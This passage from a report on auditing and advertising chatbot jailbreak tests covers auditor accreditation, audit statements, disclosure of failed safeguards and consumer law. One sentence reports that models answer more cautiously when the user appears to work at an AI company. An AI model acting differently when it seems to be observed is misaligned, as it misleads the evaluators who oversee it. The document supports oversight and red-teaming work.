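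Starting with individuals is reasonable, because an accreditor needs an agreed standard to check a firm against. Another law firm, Wiggin (2025), notes that the roadmap identified the lack of standard quality benchmarks for assurance providers as one of the barriers. An examiner can test whether a person understands sampling error or knows the main classes of attack before anyone has agreed on a complete method for jailbreak audits. That knowledge will age quickly, so a qualification from 2026 should need renewal.

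Certifying individuals also does not address the payment problem. A qualified auditor whose employer has two clients is under the same pressure as an unqualified one. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) explains that turning an occupation into a profession usually involves training or certification, and can also involve codes of conduct, membership bodies and standardised practices. A code of conduct could protect auditors who refuse to soften a report, but only if the professional body backs them and disciplines those who give in. Expulsion from a voluntary body would be a mild punishment if clients kept hiring the expelled auditor.

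The UK is at an early stage of preparing a certification scheme for AI auditors, so British buyers can't yet ask for a certified auditor. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reported that the government set up a group in June to take the work forward, in partnership with BCS, the British professional body for computing. In its first year, the group is due to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that auditors need from clients, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

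### Accrediting the testing firms

Singapore has gone straight to accrediting testing firms. On 18 May 2026 its digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme. The country's investment agency, EDB (2026), describes it as helping companies that want outsiders to jailbreak their products before launch. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the regulator IMDA, runs the programme. The foundation argued that companies struggle to find capable testers because nobody has clearly defined a qualified AI testing firm.

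The AI Verify Foundation planned to launch its accreditation programme for AI testers in the third quarter of 2026. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reported on 14 October that IMDA had announced the scheme with two other initiatives, including a guide to testing AI agents. The criteria are technical competence, financial sustainability and operational readiness, according to The Edge Singapore. The foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* page says that it recognises firms as able to evaluate AI systems against a defined scope. A buyer should therefore check that the firm's scope includes attacks on chatbots.

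The financial criterion may help with independence, since a firm close to bankruptcy has a strong reason not to offend a client. But it doesn't show whether one client supplies most of the firm's income. The three criteria The Edge Singapore lists don't include impartiality, which formal accreditation also covers.

Firms pay no application or accreditation fee, so the foundation loses no income by rejecting them. But it wants to increase the supply of testers, which gives it some reason to be lenient. Its experience comes from the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors since February 2025, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). That is about two applications per sector, which is enough to learn what testers commonly get wrong but very little basis for setting detailed requirements in a sector such as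 health care.

In May, the AI Verify Foundation (2026) named AIDX, Asenion, Knovel Engineering, PwC, Resaro and Vulcan as organisations that had shown interest. This does not mean they are accredited. Before relying on a firm, a buyer should check that it is on a list of accredited testers.

CREST, an industry body best known for accrediting companies that test computer security, introduced a similar scheme in August for firms that test systems built on generative AI and large language models. The scheme assesses providers' technical expertise, staff competence, testing methods and governance, among other things (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). Firms outside CREST's membership can also apply, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*.

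Security testers have an advantage in jailbreak audits because they are used to thinking like attackers and handling secrets, but they may be less prepared to judge whether a chatbot's reply to a distressed teenager is harmful. A shop worried about leaked customer records could reasonably start with a CREST-accredited firm. If a company's chatbot talks to children, the company should also ask who on the audit team understands children.

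### The White House accord

The largest American developers have promised to bring in outside auditors but have not settled who qualifies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point accord at the White House. It covers internal monitoring of models, controls to prevent hacking and other things, outside assessment, and review by an independent board committee. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that nobody announced a means of enforcement.

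*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company in the accord has now agreed that by 31 December 2026 it will hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timeline for technical controls. The minimum internal standards for those controls are due on 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before there are definite standards to audit against, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits.

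Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not specifying who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the accord's promise, one with a thorough audit and the other with a superficial one. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and minimum qualifications for assessors would probably favour established firms like it. The article also praises pairing SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a scheme for which Schellman is an approved auditor.

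The criticism is still correct, and a reader can check it without trusting Desai. Nothing in the four points or the December deadlines would stop a company from hiring the consultants who designed its safeguards to assess them. Some of Desai's remedies would also constrain Schellman, including disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins and independent review of the assessor's work.

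A signatory could go beyond the accord. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and the right to publish their findings. The company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not redact findings just because they were unfavourable.

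Krywko reports objections from Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, and from Chiodo. Edwards thinks the arrangement would lead to "cultural capture", in which evaluators come to see things as the staff do. Chiodo expects friendships with colleagues to make criticism harder and regards the right to redact as a serious flaw. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

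But Chiodo also argues that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Evaluators who question staff every day can't easily keep their distance from them. Fixed terms would be a workable compromise. An evaluator might serve for a year and then be barred from taking a job at the company for some time, though this would mean replacing evaluators just as they had learned how the company works. An outside arbiter should settle disputes over redactions, since a company can usually find a security reason to hide an embarrassing paragraph.

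Evaluators who use staff accounts may also get slightly different answers than other users would. In August, the non-profit laboratory Transluce found that leading models adapt to who the user appears to be, and tend to answer more cautiously when the user seems to work at an AI company. The effects were small on average.

### Who sets the scope

The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect companies more than people, overlook the most consequential ways in which risk arises, or neglect the harms that affect people most. The last two dangers remain even when the auditor is honest. In Gujarat, the pollutants and their limits were fixed before the auditor arrived, but in a jailbreak audit the client often writes the list of harms. If the contract covers only cyberattacks, even a truthful auditor will report nothing about self-harm.

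The White House accord faces all three dangers because it leaves the companies to hire the auditors and sets only broad requirements for the assessment. Singapore's programme and CREST's should make incompetent testing less common, but a client that knows its chatbot's weaknesses can still hire an accredited firm for a narrow test that avoids them.

Without waiting for a national pool of auditors, the company in the example could pay the whole fee to its certifier in advance and let the certifier choose the testers, set the list of harms after reading customer complaints, and commission a surprise retest. The certifier would still depend on the company for its own fee, so an accreditation body would have to examine the certifier too, including how often it refuses a certificate and how much of its income comes from its largest client.

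## Reporting and advertising an audit result

Customers usually see a sentence or a badge about a jailbreak test and rarely read the full report. A company can make a false claim just by shortening an honest report.

### What an audit statement must contain

An audit statement is a public account of a test, usually a page or two long. It should let any reader work out whether the result applies to the chatbot they are using. Most companies will think to include the version, the dates and the harms tested, but other details are just as important and easier to leave out.

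A public statement about an audit must say what the company fixed afterwards. If an attack succeeded and the company then changed the chatbot, the statement must say whether the testers attacked the changed version. Otherwise, readers have only the company's word that all issues were resolved. The statement must also say where to check the certificate's current status, because a salesperson may copy the statement into a slide deck that is still in use after the certificate is no longer valid.

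*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reporting the circumstances of an audit. The checklist covers who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, what might have compromised their integrity, and who reviewed their work. Under this proposal, auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

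Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading AI models, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 to 2 on each subject. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had examined, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, which includes conflicts of interest and pay. None of the 20 included conditions that would make its results obsolete. The sample is small and nearly two years old, but the June 2026 comparison with aviation certification showed the same gap in AI governance documents.

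The second template, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed its 28 criteria in consultation with 23 experts. STREAM is much stronger than Audit Cards on measurement. A report should state the number of test items and runs, the uncertainty in the results, and whether anyone compared an automated judge with people or other judges. It should also state which safeguards were active during the test, because a low score may reflect a filter rather than the model's abilities.

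| A jailbreak audit statement should give | Audit Cards | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Version and configuration | Yes | Yes |
| Dates of the test | Only the time available | No |
| Harms tested | Yes | Yes, as a threat model |
| Attacker's skill, time and access | Mostly | Partly |
| Pass mark, and whether it came before the test | No | Yes |
| Number of attempts and of different attacks | No | Number of items and runs |
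| Successes, with an uncertainty range | No | Yes |
| Judge's accuracy | No | Agreement with other judges |
| Harmless requests refused | No | No |
| Exclusions | Yes | No |
| Fixes made after the test | No | No |
| Who chose and paid the testers | Yes | No |
| Expiry date | Yes | No |
| Triggers for a new test | Yes | No |
| Where to check the current status | Only a contact for questions | No |

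A company should therefore take the measurements from STREAM and the context from Audit Cards, then add four items that both lack: the test dates, the harmless requests refused, the fixes, and the current status. It can leave out STREAM's questions about human performance, because a jailbreak audit doesn't need to measure how well a person would resist a jailbreak.

Staufer and colleagues accept that more reporting burdens small organisations and that readers may be unable to verify what auditors disclose. A complete statement can also describe a weak test. McCaslin and colleagues make the same point about STREAM, which covers the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation. But readers can recognise a weak test only if the statement gives the details.

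### Rewriting "certified safe"

Suppose the testers in the example kept good records, and the company wants to publish the March result in April. An accurate technical summary might read:

> From 9 to 13 March 2026, two testers from an outside firm attacked version 4.2 of our customer chatbot in English. They used ordinary customer accounts, with our usual system prompt, filters and tools. They tried 50 different attacks in ten wordings each, aimed at the ten kinds of prohibited output listed below. None of the 500 attempts succeeded. For attacks like these, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is between 0.6% and 6%, depending on how far the ten wordings of each attack count as separate attacks. The test was too small to give a useful rate for each kind of output. Two people read every answer and caught 29 of 30 known violations that the testers had mixed in as a check. The chatbot answered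 188 of 200 harmless requests. The testers did not try other languages or uploaded files. We set no pass mark beforehand, and we have not changed the chatbot since the test. We chose the kinds of output to test for and paid the testers. No certification body has reviewed the result. This statement expires on 13 September 2026, or earlier if we change the model, system prompt, filters or tools, or learn of an attack that works. Our security page shows its current status.

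A line for buyers, for use in a brochure or a tender, can be much shorter:

> In March 2026, outside testers whom we paid made 500 attempts in English to jailbreak version 4.2 of this chatbot, and none succeeded. This test result is not a certificate. The full statement is on our security page.

Members of the public need a different emphasis:

> This chatbot can give wrong or harmful answers. In March 2026, outside testers tried and failed to trick this version into breaking our rules. Please report any answer that worries you.

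"Certified" was removed from all three because no independent body reviewed the evidence and decided to issue a certificate. The replacement is "outside testers" rather than "independent testers" because the company chose which harms to test and paid for the testing. The lack of a pass mark belongs in the summary because, without one, the exercise was red-teaming and not strictly an audit.

The statements no longer use the word "safe" either, and each describes what the testers tried to do. The past tense and the date also matter, because "none succeeded in March" will still be true in ten years, while "Our chatbot resists jailbreaks" has to be true every day it stays on the page.

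The technical summary gives a range for the bound because the ten wordings may not count as separate attacks. It gives no figures for individual harms because there were only five different attacks per harm. If each attack counted once, five failed attacks would be compatible with a success rate as high as 45%.

The line for buyers includes the number of attempts because a buyer can follow it up in the full statement. The public line omits it because 500 sounds like a lot to someone who can't judge the number. The public line also begins with the warning, so that a customer who reads only the first sentence learns that the chatbot can be wrong rather than that it passed a test.

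When the company changes the model in June, it should take down the public line the same day. It should also add a sentence to the line for buyers: "We replaced this version on 8 June and have not yet had the new one tested." The technical summary should stay online, marked as expired, because somebody may have relied on it when buying the chatbot in May.

These statements are weaker advertising than a badge, and a company will notice the difference if its competitor displays "certified safe." A marketing department may suggest keeping the phrase and linking to the technical summary. This is a bad compromise because few customers will follow the link, and those who do will find that the summary contradicts the phrase.

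### Publishing failures without helping attackers

The March result is easy to publish because none of the 500 attacks succeeded. If 12 had succeeded, buyers would want to know which ones, and so would anyone hoping to repeat them. If the company rents its model to other businesses, the same attack may work on every chatbot built on that model, so publishing it could harm businesses that had no part in the test.

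Keeping all failures secret would be worse. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. An AI company could hide embarrassing results more easily than Merck, by calling every one a security matter.

A confidential annex resolves most of this conflict. The public statement gives the number of successful attacks, the harms and their severity, the general class of attack, and whether the company has fixed the problem. The annex contains the exact messages and answers. McCaslin and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which a developer leaves sensitive details out of its public report, gives them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that party.

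A government institute is unlikely to read a shop's annex, but the shop's certifier could. The certifier should publicly confirm that the statement counts every failure in the annex and that the redactions do not make the result look better. The model's provider should also receive the successful attacks, because it may be the only party able to fix the underlying weakness.

Even the name of a harm can help an attacker by showing where the safeguards are weakest. This is a poor reason for secrecy about ordinary harms, since anyone can find the weak spot with a few dollars' worth of automated attacks. If an unfixed weakness involves weapons, the company should delay naming the harm, and the certifier should set a date for reviewing the delay.

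Software researchers often publish the details of a flaw about 90 days after reporting it, which pressures the vendor to fix it. This practice only partly suits jailbreaks, because a fix may leave close variants working, whereas a software patch usually closes a flaw for good. Some messages should therefore stay in the annex indefinitely. That reason for secrecy doesn't apply to the number of failures, which should be public from the start.

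### How TRUSTe's seal misled people

The best-documented warning about badges comes from website privacy seals. TRUSTe, an American certifier, let sites display a seal if they met its requirements. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the seal.

Edelman judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited them automatically. The software gave each web form a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and it installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware.

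| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for how popular the sites were and whether they were commercial. It was smaller, but still present, among sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail such tests.

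A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. This could result from adverse selection, even if the seal made no company behave worse. Companies with something to hide have the most to gain from looking trustworthy, and a certifier that relies mainly on applicants' own assessments will certify many of them.

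TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Those figures show that TRUSTe did some checking, but not that its members were safer than other sites. Edelman also found that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not concluded from any of them that a member needed to change anything.

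A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. A site could send hundreds of emails a week and still meet TRUSTe's rules on privacy. Edelman, who discloses a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that users take a seal as a general sign of good business practice. That answer is reasonable, and users could read "certified safe" just as broadly when it is applied to an AI system.

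The rival BBBOnLine privacy seal did better, with only three untrustworthy sites among the 287 it certified (1.0%). BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, but it was slow, certified few sites and eventually closed the programme to new applicants. The good result could be luck, because a group of 287 sites no better than the rest would still have included three or fewer untrustworthy ones about 7% of the time.

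This evidence is about two seals from 20 years ago, so it can't show that AI badges mislead people today. But the incentives are similar, because the applicant pays and users can't check the claim.

TRUSTe told the public that it recertified every member each year, a promise that matters even more for chatbots. In November 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled, so no court ruled on the allegation. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, TRUSTe put the missed checks at less than 10% of the total.

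TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, which is less than $200 for each missed check. According to Edelman, a site could pay up to $7,999 a year for the seal. In March 2015, the FTC approved the final order, which bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process (FTC, 2015).

The FTC's second charge concerned a sentence that TRUSTe had given members for their websites, which described TRUSTe as a non-profit organisation. TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008 but kept recertifying sites that still used the sentence. In its advice to other businesses after the case, the FTC said this had given those sites the means to deceive consumers. A chatbot certifier that supplies the words "tested every quarter" should check that its clients remove them if the tests stop.

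### Advertising law in the US, EU and UK

All three jurisdictions can act against a false safety claim without a special law on AI. In the US, the FTC Act bans deceptive acts in commerce. Under FTC policy, as quoted by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, if reasonable consumers could understand a claim in more than one way, the seller is liable for any meaning that is false. "Certified safe" could mean that an outside body issued a certificate or that the chatbot won't cause harm. For the company in the example, the first meaning is false and no test could prove the second.

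A seller also needs evidence before it makes a claim. Workado advertised that its tool could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy. According to the FTC, independent testing found that the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose text. The FTC alleged that Workado had developed the tool for academic writing but sold it for all kinds of text. In August 2025 the FTC finalized an order that bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of such products without competent and reliable evidence. A company that tested its chatbot only in English but advertised it as jailbreak-resistant in general would be making much the same mistake.

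The FTC's case against IntelliVision involved a claim even closer to one about jailbreaks. The company sold facial recognition software and claimed that nobody could fool it with a photo or video. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate support for this, and in January 2025 it finalised an order against misrepresenting how well the software works. Saying that a system can't be fooled or can't be jailbroken is a claim about every future attacker, so 500 failed attacks aren't enough to support it.

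Enforcement is still limited. DLA Piper (2026) counted three new FTC cases over deceptive AI marketing between April 2025 and February 2026. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over false claims, unrelated to safety, about an AI marketing service.

That may change. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported on 30 September that the FTC had confirmed it was investigating the risks these companies' technology poses to consumers. The investigation covers alleged unfair or deceptive acts, according to an ABC News report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). The FTC has not accused any of the companies of breaking the law.

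Under American trademark law, a certifier that owns a registered certification mark can also sue a company that displays it without permission. The certifier may lose the registration if it doesn't control how others use the mark, so it has its own reason to pursue former clients that keep displaying an old badge.

EU law is more explicit about badges. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 lists practices that are always unfair to consumers, so a regulator does not have to prove that anyone was misled. One is displaying a trust mark or quality mark without authorisation. Another is claiming that a public or private body has approved a product when it has not, or when the trader has not complied with the terms of the approval. A company that kept a certifier's badge after changing its model in breach of the certification agreement would probably fall under the second practice.

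The list works less well against a badge that the company designed itself, because the company needs no one else's permission to display it. A regulator would have to rely on the directive's general ban on misleading consumers, which can apply even to a literally true statement. EU law is stricter about environmental and social claims. Since 27 September 2026, a company may not display a sustainability label unless a public authority established it or it is based on a certification scheme with independent monitoring. A similar rule for AI safety badges would be sensible, because customers are no better able to check a chatbot's safeguards than a factory's emissions.

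An ordinary shop's chatbot cannot carry the CE marking as a substitute, because companies may put the marking only on products for which EU law requires it.

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 keeps the EU's bans on unauthorised marks and false claims of approval. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules, without going to court first. The UK's advertising code also requires companies to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before they publish them. A company that advertised such a claim about its chatbot before commissioning the test to support it would be in breach even if the chatbot then passed.

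Most of these EU and UK rules protect consumers. Separate laws on misleading advertising protect business buyers, but a business making a large purchase should also write the version, the retests and the duty to report changes into its contract.

### Questions to ask about a badge

A buyer can learn a good deal by asking the vendor a few questions:

1. Who issued the badge? If the vendor designed it, the buyer should treat it as advertising.
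2. Does the issuer's own website list the certificate as valid today? Anyone can copy an image.
3. Which version, tools and data does it cover? *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* warns that if the scope is as vague as "the agent", the certificate usually won't cover what the buyer will actually use.
4. What did the testers try to make the chatbot do, and what did they leave out? Desai points out that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement when major risks fall outside the scope.
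5. How many different attacks did they try, how many succeeded, and what was the pass mark?
6. When did someone outside the company last attack the chatbot, and what has changed since?
7. Who chose and paid the testers, and did they help to design the safeguards?
8. How many rounds of testing did it take to pass, and may the buyer see the results of the earlier ones?
9. How many applicants has the issuer refused, and how many certificates has it withdrawn? Edelman cites only two revocations in TRUSTe's first ten years.

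A vendor may have good reasons to withhold the attack messages, but it can answer these questions without revealing them. A buyer with time for only one question should ask which version the testers attacked and when, because a vendor that can't answer doesn't know whether the badge applies to the chatbot it is selling.
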